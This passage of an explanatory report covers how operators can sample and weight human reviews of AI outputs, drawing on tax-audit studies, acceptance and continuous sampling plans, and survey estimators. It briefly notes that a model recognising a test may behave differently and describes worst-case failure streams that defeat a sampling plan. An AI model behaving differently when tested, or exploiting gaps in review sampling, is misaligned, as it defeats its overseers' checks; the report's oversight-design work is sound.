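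The size of the gap is uncertain because it has changed between versions of the research. In the 2022 draft, Bachas and colleagues found that inspectors were only 4 percentage points less likely to start the algorithm's audits, and that the payments they demanded from firms were statistically equivalent under the two methods. In an earlier abstract of the later paper, Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%. The most recent figure is 47%, which Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) repeated in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* after World Bank staff had checked that the analysis could be reproduced.

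A shortage of data explains part of the result. Information from other sources was available for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the 2022 draft, the algorithm was more likely than the inspectors to uncover evasion among firms with such data and less likely among firms without it. Inspectors could also use their own knowledge of businesses, which no database recorded. They chose larger firms, with reported revenues 50–80% higher on average than those the algorithm chose, so detecting the same rate of evasion would bring in more money.

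The study's main weakness is that the same inspectors carried out both kinds of audit. They knew which cases they had chosen, and managers could only urge them to put equal effort into the rest. A more willing inspector might have found more evasion in those cases. In one part of the experiment, inspectors received the reasons for a firm's high risk and the supporting data. This made them more likely to start the audit but didn't significantly increase what they found, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the cases was not the whole problem.

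An organisation that tests a new failure score on its own reviewers faces the same problem. It can avoid much of this difficulty by mixing outputs chosen by the score, by reviewers and at random into one queue, without telling reviewers how each was chosen. Differences in what reviewers find across the three groups would then depend more on how the outputs were chosen than on how hard reviewers worked.

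Algorithms did better in another part of Senegal's tax system. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, varied how far officials in the capital relied on algorithms to value buildings for property tax. Judged against professional assessors' valuations, the algorithms were significantly more accurate than officials using their discretion. They also made the tax fairer, both between similar properties and between cheap and expensive ones. Valuing a building is probably easier than detecting tax evasion, because a census-taker can see many of the features that determine a building's price, whereas a firm that evades tax tries to hide the evidence.

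### Who bears the checks

Targeting also determines who gets checked. An audit takes up a taxpayer's time and causes worry even if it finds nothing, and this burden can fall very unevenly. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't use race to select returns or record it, so the researchers inferred it statistically from names and places of residence, which is why they give a range.

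An important source of the gap was the earned income tax credit, a refundable credit that can pay low- and moderate-income workers even if they owe no tax. Among people who claimed it, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. Elzayn and colleagues traced much of this difference to the IRS giving priority to finding wrongly claimed credits over other kinds of underpaid tax.

Two invented returns show how the choice of prediction target can decide who gets audited.

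| Return | Possible problem | Chance of the problem | Tax at stake | Expected underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Credit claimed for a child who doesn't qualify | 50% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| B | Unreported business income | 30% | $10,000 | $3,000 |

A model that predicts whether a return contains any error ranks A first. So does a model that predicts wrongly claimed credits, because its target excludes B's problem. A model that predicts the total amount of underpaid tax ranks B first. None of these models uses race, and all three could be perfectly accurate. But if returns like A are more common among Black claimants than returns like B, the first two models will direct more audits at Black taxpayers.

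Elzayn and colleagues simulated auditing the same number of people who claimed the credit, but selecting their returns by total underreported tax. This recovered more tax and lowered the audit rate for Black taxpayers, which reduced the disparity. It also moved audits away from checking whether claimed children qualified and towards checking business income and deductions. The result comes from models of audit selection, so it doesn't establish what would happen if the IRS changed its practice. Business income can take longer to examine than a claim for a child, so the same number of audits could require more staff.

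*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* reports a similar effect for income. Models that predicted the amount of underpaid tax, instead of whether a return was likely to have a problem, moved audits towards people with high incomes and raised more revenue.

The IRS has been slow to act on outside advice about its audits. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 16 recommendations in three earlier GAO reports, one of which dealt with fairness in choosing which returns with refundable credits to audit. By December 2025 the IRS had implemented two of the 16. Its listed AI applications grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, although 77 of those were still in development.

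Reviewing the AI outputs that some people receive too rarely can also be unfair, because review often protects the recipient. Suppose a company trains its failure score on customers' complaints about a chatbot. If customers who write in a second language rarely complain, the model will learn to treat wrong answers to them as correct, and reviewers will seldom see those answers. Training the score on failures that reviewers found in a random sample of answers would avoid this bias, provided the reviewers judge answers equally well in every language.

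## When is checking a sample enough to accept a whole batch?

After reviewers check the outputs with the highest failure scores, the operator still has to decide what to do with the rest. In the running example, reviewers who check the 400 highest-scoring answers leave 9,600 unread and have 100 reviews left. The operator can use these for acceptance sampling, in which reviewers check a random sample and the operator uses the result to decide whether to release the whole batch.

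*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) dates the first concepts of this method to 1924. The method got a large boost in the Second World War from the need to assure the quality of war material, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982).

### How a single sampling plan works

A single sampling plan consists of two numbers, a sample size n and an acceptance number c. Reviewers check n outputs drawn at random and accept the batch if they find at most c failures. If a share p of a large batch fails, then

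probability of acceptance = Σ (from d = 0 to c) [n! / (d! (n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

Each term is the binomial probability of finding exactly d failures. Plotting the total against p gives the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. With c = 0, every sampled output must be sound, so the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n.

The binomial formula assumes that the batch is much larger than the sample. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb that the sample should be under a tenth of the batch. For smaller batches, the paper uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the batch shrinking as reviewers draw from it.

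This is how a plan with n = 100 and c = 0 treats batches of 9,600:

| Failure rate in the batch | Chance of acceptance | Average failure rate after inspection | Average outputs checked per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.30% | 3,850 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.36% | 6,120 |
| 2% | 13% | 0.26% | 8,340 |
| 3% | 5% | 0.14% | 9,150 |

The last two columns assume that reviewers check every output in a rejected batch and repair the failures.

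The *consumer's risk* is the chance that a plan accepts a batch whose failure rate is at the limit of what the recipient will tolerate. The *producer's risk* is the chance that it rejects a batch of ordinary quality. If the limit is 3% and ordinary batches have a failure rate of 0.5%, this plan has a consumer's risk of 5% and a producer's risk of 39%.

Accepting a batch only when the sample contains no failures is often inefficient. Dodge and Romig compared plans for batches of 1,000 pieces, each with a 10% chance of accepting a batch with 3% defects. Ordinary batches had 0.45% defects.

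| Sample size | Defects allowed | Producer's risk | Average pieces checked per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

The smallest sample requires the most labour because it results in a full check of more than a quarter of good batches. Dodge and Romig also designed double sampling, in which inspectors take a second sample only if the first is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

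Klie and colleagues applied these plans to batches of human labels for training data. The plans needed up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with similar guarantees, because they only produce a decision to accept or reject each batch.

### What happens to a rejected batch

The average failure rate after inspection is called the average outgoing quality. For a batch of N outputs it is

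average outgoing quality = probability of acceptance × p × (N − n) / N

The average failure rate after inspection is low when few outputs fail, and also when many fail, because reviewers then reject most batches and clean them up. It is highest in between, and NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calls this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*. If reviewers sample 100 outputs and accept the batch only when none fail (n = 100, c = 0), the limit is about 0.36%, reached when about 1% of incoming outputs are failures. Because this limit is an average, a single accepted batch can still be much worse.

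The guarantee depends on the full checks, which take a lot of work. In the running example, the 9,600 remaining answers include 110 failures, a rate of 1.15%. A random sample of 100 finds none of them about 32% of the time. The rest of the time, reviewers would have to read the other 9,500 answers, which is 19 times their daily budget. If the operator can't do that, the plan provides no outgoing quality limit. The operator could instead delay the batch or have a different model redo the work. It should not keep drawing new samples until one passes, because this batch would pass at least one of three attempts about 68% of the time.

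Accepting and rejecting batches is useful only if some have higher underlying failure rates than others. If every day's remainder has the same underlying rate, the plan holds back two-thirds of them even though they are no worse than the ones it accepts. Telling better batches from worse ones also takes more than 100 reviews. To accept about nine in ten batches with a 1.15% failure rate and only one in ten with a 3% rate, reviewers would need to check about 390 outputs from each batch and allow up to 7 failures.

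### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the 100 random reviews find nothing wrong. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.95%

The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the residual failure rate is below about 3%, or about 283 of the 9,600 outputs. The true number is 110, so the bound is correct but loose. For larger samples, the bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the sample size. This is known as the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing AI agents that operate computer networks, uses it to calculate that showing a damage rate below 1% takes a few hundred runs without damage in each condition.

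These calculations assume, as Dodge and Romig did, that inspectors never miss a defect. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the failures they see, the chance that a sample appears clean rises from 32% to 50%, and the upper bound rises to 4.9%, or about 470 outputs.

### Score bands as separate batches

Dodge and Romig advised inspectors to form each batch from pieces made under the same conditions and to avoid mixing products likely to differ in quality. Treating the 9,600 remaining answers as one batch would go against this advice, since their failure scores suggest that some are riskier than others. The operator can instead divide them into bands by score and treat each band as a batch.

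Suppose that, when answers are ranked by predicted failure score, the 1,600 after the top 400 contain 70 failures (4.4%) and the lowest 8,000 contain 40 (0.5%). If the operator reviews 50 random answers from each band and accepts a band only when it finds no failures, the riskier band passes about 11% of the time and the safer one about 78%. Judging the bands separately lets the operator release the safer one without the other, which a single decision on all 9,600 answers would not allow.

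Splitting the sample between the two bands gives a looser limit on each band's failure rate. If 50 reviews find no failures, the upper limit is still 5.8%, or 465 outputs in the safer band. An operator that already expects the riskier band to fail might do better to hold it back and use all 100 reviews on the safer one. If those reviews found no failures, the upper limit for the safer band would drop to about 236 outputs.

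The test is valid even if the score is wrong, because reviewers sample at random within each band. A useless score just produces bands with similar failure rates. The operator needs to fix the band boundaries before seeing any results, and weight each band by its size when combining the estimates. The operator can also define bands by task type or model version, if those separate good work from bad better than the score does.

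### Sampling a continuous stream

A chatbot's answers don't arrive in batches. Dodge proposed a plan for continuous production in 1943, known as CSP-1, which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out in two steps:

1. Check every output until i in a row are sound.
2. Then check only a fraction f, chosen at random. On finding a failure, return to step 1.

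If failures occur independently at a constant rate p, the average share of outputs checked is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

and the average failure rate after inspection is p × (1 − F). Take i = 100 and f = 10%. At the 1.15% failure rate of the running example, a spell of full checking lasts 189 outputs on average and a spell of sampling lasts 873. Reviewers check 26% of the stream, or about 2,500 answers a day, when they have only 100 reviews to spare. If the failure rate were 0.1%, they would check 11%. The plan therefore suits work that is already good, with reviewers who can step in when it isn't.

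Later versions are slower to return to full checking. CSP-2 does so only if a second failure turns up soon after the first. CSP-3 adds a check of the next four items after any failure, which gives some protection against a sudden run of bad work.

With i = 100 and f = 10%, the outgoing quality limit for CSP-1 is about 1.1%. That figure requires what engineers call statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant probability of failure and no dependence between one item and the next. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that CSP-1 still guarantees a limit without control, but a different one:

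limit without control = (1 − f) / (1 + i × f)

For the same plan, this is 8.2%. The worst case is a stream that is perfect for 100 outputs, until full checking stops, and then consists entirely of failures until a reviewer catches one. Catching one takes 10 outputs on average, so 9 of the 110 outputs are failures that get through. Hryniewicz reports the common criticism that only an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector would produce such a stream. Ordinary AI errors are probably much less damaging than this, but they aren't under statistical control, so an operator shouldn't rely on the 1.1%.

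### Skipping whole batches

Skip-lot sampling applies the same idea to batches. *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990) traces it to Dodge in 1955. Under the standard version, SkSP-2, inspectors sample every batch until i in a row pass. They then sample each new batch with probability f and accept the others without inspection, until a sampled batch fails. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), the current international standard, reserves skip-lot plans for suppliers with satisfactory quality assurance and effective controls.

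Meta has a similar rule to skip-lot sampling: an agent's code changes can skip review after a clean 60-day record. Skip-lot sampling also keeps testing some batches at random, however good the record is.

Boarnet and Powell (2025), in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, simulated these plans for ammunition factories. When quality was stable and acceptable, SkSP-2 with i = 6 and f = 10% cut testing by 87% and accepted no bad batches, since there were none. Other patterns of quality gave worse results:

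| Quality from batch to batch | Bad batches accepted when every batch is tested | Bad batches accepted with SkSP-2 | Reduction in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jumps | 2.3% | 5.1% | 60% |
| Gradual drift with random variation | 16.2% | 19.6% | 37% |
| Erratic, with no trend | 30.3% | 79.6% | 70% |

Boarnet and Powell also tried a plan that gives recent results more weight and becomes more likely to test the longer it has gone without testing. It accepted fewer bad batches after sudden jumps (2.8–3.3%, depending on the setting). It still accepted at least 71% of bad batches when quality was erratic, because a good record helps only if the next batch resembles the last few.

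### When errors cluster

AI failures often share a cause. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had worsened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced part of the problem to a bug in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to discard the model's earlier reasoning once, when the user returned, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive.

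Clustering of this kind doesn't invalidate a sample if reviewers draw individual outputs at random from the whole batch. A random sample of 100 answers has about a 32% chance of including none of the 110 failures, whether they are scattered or all in one place. Problems arise when reviewers choose a more convenient way to sample. Suppose the 9,600 answers belong to 960 sessions of ten answers each, and the 110 failures fill 11 of those sessions. Reading whole sessions saves time because the reviewer has to learn the context only once per session. But ten random sessions, which also contain 100 answers, would include no failures about 89% of the time.

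Reading consecutive answers is just as risky. If the failures all fell within one hour of the day, a reviewer who read 100 answers from a randomly chosen hour would miss them 23 times out of 24.

Klie and colleagues advise choosing a sampling unit so that errors in different units are independent. In image labelling, for example, they would sample whole images rather than the individual boxes drawn on them. For an AI agent, the equivalent unit is the session or the whole task. A team that reads ten sessions should treat its sample size as ten, however many answers those sessions contain.

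Random sampling supports a verdict only on the batch that reviewers sampled. A later batch may draw on a different faulty document or meet a different bug, so the result may not hold for it. CSP-1 and skip-lot plans, however, rely on past results to predict the quality of later output.

### After a model update

An update can make earlier checks a poor guide to new outputs, even if it improves the AI system on average. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for questions that an old version of a model answered correctly and the new version got wrong. They tested five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those. No single signal predicted the new errors across all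 tasks and updates. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may make fewer new errors.

Failures can move into a score band that used to be safe. The overall failure rate might fall from 2% to 1.5% while the rate in the lowest-score band doubles. An operator that had stopped testing that band because of its record would be slow to notice. Under a skip-lot plan that tests 10% of batches (f = 10%), an average of nine batches are accepted untested before the next test.

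The simplest safeguard is to restart the count of clean outputs or batches after every update. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI agents. A new model version suspends the agent and cancels the operator's monitoring baseline for it, and the agent returns only after passing a new validation. The proposal permits no exceptions for higher-risk agents.

Such rules work only if the operator knows when something changed, and it may not know. Only one of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints involved idle sessions. In the other two, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning and added an instruction to write more briefly. The models' names stayed the same, and the company's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day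 and failed one the next. That might reflect an unannounced change by the provider, though models' answers also vary by chance. An operator that can't anticipate changes has to keep sampling every band at random.

### Rare and severe failures

Some failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, are so harmful that the tolerable number is zero. Accepting a batch only when the sample contains no failures (c = 0) doesn't guarantee that the batch contains none. If one of the day's 10,000 outputs is a severe failure, a random sample of 100 will include it 1% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding it, reviewers would have to check 9,500 outputs.

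Pooling reviews from many days helps, but slowly. By the rule of three, showing that severe failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs takes about 30,000 random reviews with no severe failures, or 300 days at 100 reviews a day. The operator would probably have updated the AI system several times by then, and each update makes the earlier reviews weaker evidence about the current system.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean test result favors a lower failure rate over a higher one. A run of 520 test prompts with no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely if the system's rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the tests are roughly independent and that reviewers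 score them consistently.

For rare harms, Kaur proposes a test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. If a deliberate attempt to provoke the failure succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 10% of the time on an acceptable one, a single unsuccessful attempt is nine times as likely on the acceptable system. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. These success rates are hypothetical, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

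Dodge and Romig thought sampling might not be suitable when a defect affected something vital to how the product worked and inspectors could check every piece. An operator can apply this to AI outputs by requiring approval for every action of a dangerous type and sampling the rest.

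## How can errors in unreviewed outputs be measured?

Acceptance sampling ends in a decision to release or hold a batch. Operators often also need to know how many failures the released outputs contain. Without that number, they can't calculate the capture rate or tell whether a new model version is better than the old one.

Targeted review alone can't measure the total number of failures. In the running example, reviewers find 90 failures among the 400 highest-scoring answers. The day's total could be anything from 90, if the other 9,600 answers are all correct, to 9,690, if they are all wrong. Choi and colleagues call such limits identification bounds. To narrow them, the operator has to know how likely each answer was to be reviewed.

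### Verification bias

Medical researchers faced this problem when measuring the accuracy of diagnostic tests. Doctors order a biopsy more often for patients whose scans look suspicious, so researchers learn the true diagnosis mainly for those patients. *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) analysed the resulting verification bias and gave a correction.

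A failure score is like a medical scan, and human review is like a biopsy. Suppose reviewers read the 400 answers with the highest failure scores and a random 100 of the rest, and find 90 failures in the first group and one in the second.

| Measure of the score | Using only the 500 reviewed answers | True value for all 10,000 | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that are in the top 400 | 90 of 91 (99%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 90 of 186 (48%) |
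| Share of sound answers that are outside the top 400 | 99 of 409 (24%) | 9,490 of 9,800 (97%) | 9,504 of 9,814 (97%) |

Reviewers read every high-scoring answer but only about one in 100 of the rest. Counting only the reviewed answers therefore makes the score appear to catch nearly every failure and wrongly flag most sound answers, when both rates are actually lower.

The correction multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's size. The top 400 outputs have a failure rate of 22.5%, which gives 90 failures. The audited sample has a failure rate of 1%, which gives 96 failures when applied to the 9,600 outputs it represents. The total is 186.

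This works only if, within each group, an answer's chance of review doesn't depend on whether it is wrong. Random selection guarantees that, but selection by user complaints doesn't. Suppose reviewers skip the random audits and read 40 low-scoring answers that users complained about, 20 of which are wrong. The same calculation would estimate 4,800 failures in a pile that contains 110.

### Elusion tests in legal document search

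In a large lawsuit, lawyers may have to find the relevant documents among millions. Software ranks the documents by predicted relevance, and the lawyers read from the top and set the rest aside. They then run an *elusion test*, reading a random sample of the documents they set aside to estimate elusion, the share of those documents that are relevant. Elusion corresponds to the residual failure rate. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the lawyers found, corresponds to the capture rate.

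One weakness of the test is that elusion can be low even if the search was poor. If only 1% of the documents are relevant, a party that discarded everything would have an elusion rate of 1% and a recall of zero. In the running example, targeted review has missed 55% of the failures, even though the elusion rate is only 1.15%.

Lawyers can use the elusion rate to estimate recall, but small samples make this estimate unstable. These are the possible results of 100 random audits in the running example, where the true total is 200 and the true capture rate is 45%:

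| Failures found | Approximate chance | Estimated total | Estimated capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 90 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 186 | 48% |
| 2 | 21% | 282 | 32% |
| 3 or more | 11% | 378 or more | 24% or less |

On almost one day in three, the audits find no failures and targeted review appears perfect, but a clean sample of this size can't rule out about 280 missed failures.

Reviewers also raise false alarms as well as missing failures, and false alarms distort the estimate most when failures are rare. If reviewers wrongly reject just 1% of sound answers, 100 daily audits will produce about one false alarm along with about one real failure. The estimated number of failures in the unreviewed pile would then average about 205 instead of 110. A second reviewer can easily check every apparent failure, since there are only one or two a day.

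### Weighting each review

The totals in the table are *stratified estimates*. The operator divides the outputs into groups, or strata, reviews a random sample from each group, and scales up the results:

estimated failures = Σ (over groups j) N_j × k_j / n_j

The estimated total number of failures is the sum of N_j × k_j/n_j over all groups, where N_j is the number of outputs in group j, n_j is the number reviewed and k_j is the number of failures found. If reviewers find 90 failures in a fully reviewed group of 400 outputs and one failure in 100 audits from a group of 9,600, the estimate is 400 × 90/400 + 9,600 × 1/100 = 186.

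The variance of this estimate is the sum over groups of

N_j² × (1 − n_j/N_j) × S_j² / n_j

where S_j² is roughly p_j(1 − p_j) for a group with failure rate p_j. A fully reviewed group adds nothing to the variance because 1 − n_j/N_j is zero. All the uncertainty in the running example therefore comes from the 9,600 other answers, and the standard error is about 102 failures. Averaging the estimates from 20 days would reduce it to about 23, provided that the AI system and its work stay much the same.

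The *Horvitz-Thompson estimator* extends this idea to outputs that each have their own chance of review. That chance, known in advance, is the output's *inclusion probability*, π. The estimator gives each reviewed failure a weight of one over its inclusion probability:

estimated failures = Σ (over reviewed failures i) 1 / π_i

A failure with a 5% inclusion probability enters one sample in 20 on average and counts as 20 failures when it does. On average, it therefore counts once: π × (1/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = 1, where π is the inclusion probability. In the running example, the top 400 answers have an inclusion probability of 1, so each failure among them counts once. The others have a probability of 100/9,600, so each sampled failure among them counts as 96. This gives the same total as the stratified estimate.

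Weighting cannot account for outputs that had no chance of review. Koomullil (2026) notes in *Counting Under Disagreement* that reviewers who read only the largest or most uncertain items cannot get an unbiased estimate for the unread items unless they add further assumptions. The operator should also record each inclusion probability at the time of selection, because it may be unable to reconstruct the probabilities after the scores or rules change.

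### Dividing audits between score bands

With the same two score bands as before (1,600 riskier answers with 70 failures and 8,000 safer ones with 40), the operator can improve its estimate by choosing how many audits to give each band. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the variance by making each sample size proportional to

N_j × S_j

so large bands and bands with more varied results receive more audits.

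| Division of the 100 audits | Riskier band | Safer band | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to band size | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Neyman allocation | 37 | 63 | 89 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 92 |
| Mostly to the riskier band | 90 | 10 | 181 |

Concentrating the audits on the riskier band would catch more failures but nearly double the error of the estimate. With only ten audits in the safer band, each audited answer represents 800 answers, so a single failure there adds 800 to the estimated number of failures.

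Choi and colleagues tested different ways of allocating human labels to GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, 80.54% of which were correct. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated human checking 5,000 times for each method. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every confidence band received the same number. It fell to 2.46 points when they allocated labels in proportion to band size. Neyman allocation, using variances that an operator wouldn't know in advance, gave an error of 2.41 points.

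Equal allocation did badly because GPT-5.5 gave most answers similar confidence, so some bands contained few answers but received as many labels as the largest band. The drop from 4.56 to 2.46 points therefore doesn't measure how much confidence scores improve on simple random sampling. By the standard formula, a simple random sample of 200 answers would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so a proportional sample would need about a fifth fewer labels for the same precision.

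An operator can estimate the variances with a pilot. Choi and colleagues first check ten outputs from each band and use the results to allocate the remaining labels. Before calculating the variance, they add half a correct answer and half a wrong one to each band's pilot results. A band with ten correct answers therefore has an estimated failure rate of about 4.5% instead of zero, and it continues to receive labels. In the final estimate, they count the pilot outputs as known and scale up only the later sample. Pooling the two samples could bias the estimate because the pilot results influenced the size of the later sample.

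### Dividing audits between tasks

The same logic applies when a company wants a separate failure rate for each of several tasks, such as answering customers and classifying complaints. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* gives a version of Neyman's rule that includes the importance of each task and the cost of a human label:

number of labels ∝ √(importance × remaining variance / cost per label)

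The remaining variance is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions can't explain. A task with four times as much remaining variance receives twice as many labels, and a task whose labels cost four times as much receives half as many.

The company doesn't know the remaining variance in advance, so the paper proposes a policy that estimates it as labels are collected. The policy starts with three labels per task. After each label, it updates its estimates and assigns the next label to the task where that label should reduce error most per dollar. It adds an allowance for tasks with few labels, since their early results may be misleading.

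In a simulation with 100 tasks, this policy matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer labels. It needed at most 4.5% fewer labels on a real survey of 68 questions, where GPT-4.1-mini predicted individual people's answers. The survey questions differed less in difficulty than the simulated tasks. The policy helped more when tasks also differed in importance and cost. It reduced error by up to 40% in invented scenarios where difficulty, importance and cost varied together.

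In the survey, equal allocation was more accurate than the policy when there were fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. The main problem was questions with only two possible answers. If the early answers to such a question happened to agree, the policy underestimated the variance and stopped collecting answers too soon.

This problem could be worse for AI failures, which are usually rarer than minority answers in a survey. If a task has a 2% failure rate, 20 random audits find no failures about two-thirds of the time. An operator with only a few dozen audits per task would probably do better to divide them equally, or by importance, until it has more data.

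### Active statistical inference

Bands treat all the outputs inside them alike. *Active statistical inference* can give each output its own inclusion probability, and it also uses the failure scores to improve the estimate. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, set out the method for averages. Written for a total number of failures, their estimator is

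estimated failures = Σ (over all outputs) f_i + Σ (over reviewed outputs) (y_i − f_i) / π_i

Here f_i is the predicted probability of failure, and y_i is 1 if the reviewer finds a failure and 0 otherwise. The f_i terms add up to the predicted number of failures, and the remaining terms use the reviewed outputs to correct this prediction.

Suppose an output has a predicted failure probability of 5% and an inclusion probability of 10%. If nobody reviews it, it adds 0.05 to the total. If someone reviews it and it is a failure, it adds 0.05 + 0.95/0.10 = 9.55. Over many possible samples, a failure with these probabilities adds an average of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 9.55 = 1, which is the correct count. A sound output with the same probabilities adds an average of 0.

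The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the scores are badly calibrated. For example, Koomullil estimated how many dollars of private grants to US universities were for research, judging by the short purpose that donors wrote on their tax filings. Eight AI-based predictors gave totals from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After Koomullil corrected each one with the same sample of 651 texts that people had read, the totals ranged only from $13.4 billion to $13.8 billion.

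Better scores make the estimate more precise. For the average of N outputs, the variance is

(1/N) × [Var(y) + average of (y − f)² × (1/π − 1)]

Raising an output's inclusion probability reduces its contribution to this variance, especially when the prediction is far from the truth. The best inclusion probability is proportional to the prediction's root-mean-square error, which is √(f(1 − f)) for a calibrated score f.

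| Predicted chance of failure | √(f(1 − f)) | Audit rate relative to an output scored 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 3 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 1 |

Targeted review would start with outputs scored 99%, because they are the most likely to fail. But reviewing them is no more useful for measuring errors than reviewing outputs scored 1%, since the operator can already predict both results with confidence. The audit rates also rise much more slowly than the risk. An output scored 50% is 50 times as likely to fail as one scored 1%, but the method reviews it only five times as often.

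### When the scores are poor

Active sampling can produce very inaccurate estimates if the scores are overconfident, as AI models' predictions often are. Suppose an answer's score is so low that the operator gives it an inclusion probability of 0.1%. If the answer is wrong and reviewers happen to see it, it adds about 1,000 failures to the estimate, five times the true daily total. It is far more likely that reviewers won't see it, which leaves the estimate slightly too low and the sample with no sign of the problem.

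Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a Pew Research Center survey taken after a US election. They estimated a candidate's approval rate by questioning only some of the people and using a model to predict the other answers from demographic data. They deliberately trained the model on little data, so its uncertainty estimates were poor. Over 500 trials, active sampling gave less precise results than choosing people uniformly at random, and its precision varied much more from trial to trial.

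Their remedy is to mix the active rule with uniform sampling:

π_mixed = (1 − ρ) × π_active + ρ × π_uniform

The value of ρ sets how much the operator relies on the scores when choosing what to review, from fully at 0 to not at all at 1. The operator estimates how large the prediction errors are, tries values of ρ between 0 and 1, and keeps the one with the lowest estimated variance. As a further protection, it assumes that its error estimates could be wrong by a certain amount and chooses the ρ that works best in the worst case. Allowing for more error can move the rule closer to uniform sampling.

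Li and colleagues prove that the best mixture is at least as precise as either rule alone if the operator has enough data to estimate ρ accurately. In the election survey, the mixture was more precise than both. Even a rough mixture limits how large the weights can get. In the running example, uniform sampling gives each of the 9,600 answers a 1.04% chance of audit. If half of the probability comes from uniform sampling, every answer has at least a 0.52% chance, so no weight can exceed 192.

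### Counting money instead of outputs

A wrong $20 refund and a wrong $20,000 refund each add one to a count of failures. To estimate the money involved in errors, the operator should review large items more often. Suppose the unreviewed pile contains 9,000 payments of $100 and 600 payments of $10,000. The large payments account for 87% of the money, but a uniform sample of 100 would include only about six of them. If the chance of audit is proportional to the amount, about 87 of the 100 audits go to large payments. Each wrong payment that reviewers find then adds $69,000 to the estimated total of wrong payments, whatever its own size.

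Koomullil combines the amount with the uncertainty of the prediction:

inclusion probability ∝ dollars × √(f(1 − f))

In the grant data, a reviewer's judgment of one text could apply to thousands of grants. The word "Education" appeared as the purpose of 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion. Koomullil tested ways of choosing texts by hiding the labels of the 651 texts that people had already read, then revealing only the labels of the texts each method selected.

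In the most realistic test, Koomullil started with no labels. Koomullil used a quarter of the labeling budget on texts chosen in proportion to their dollar amounts, trained a predictor on the results, and chose the rest with a mixture of the formula and dollar-based sampling. With 100 labels, the typical error in the research total was $1.36 billion, 42% less than the $2.35 billion for dollar-based sampling without a predictor. The reduction ranged from 9% to 36% when Koomullil treated an individual reader's labels or the majority view as correct, instead of the labels that the readers had agreed on together.

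Poor calibration reversed the result. When scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, the formula alone had a typical error of $2.39 billion with 100 labels, compared with $1.31 billion for sampling by dollars and $1.41 billion for an equal mixture of the two.

Koomullil also tested trusting the most confident AI labels and having people check only the others. The trusted labels were wrong for just 0.2% of the dollars they covered, but the 95% confidence interval for the total became unreliable. It contained the true figure 93% of the time with a budget of 25 human labels and only 40% with 150, because the extra labels narrowed the interval without correcting the total for errors in the trusted labels. An operator that never audits the outputs it rates safest would have the same problem, and reviewing more of the other outputs would not solve it.

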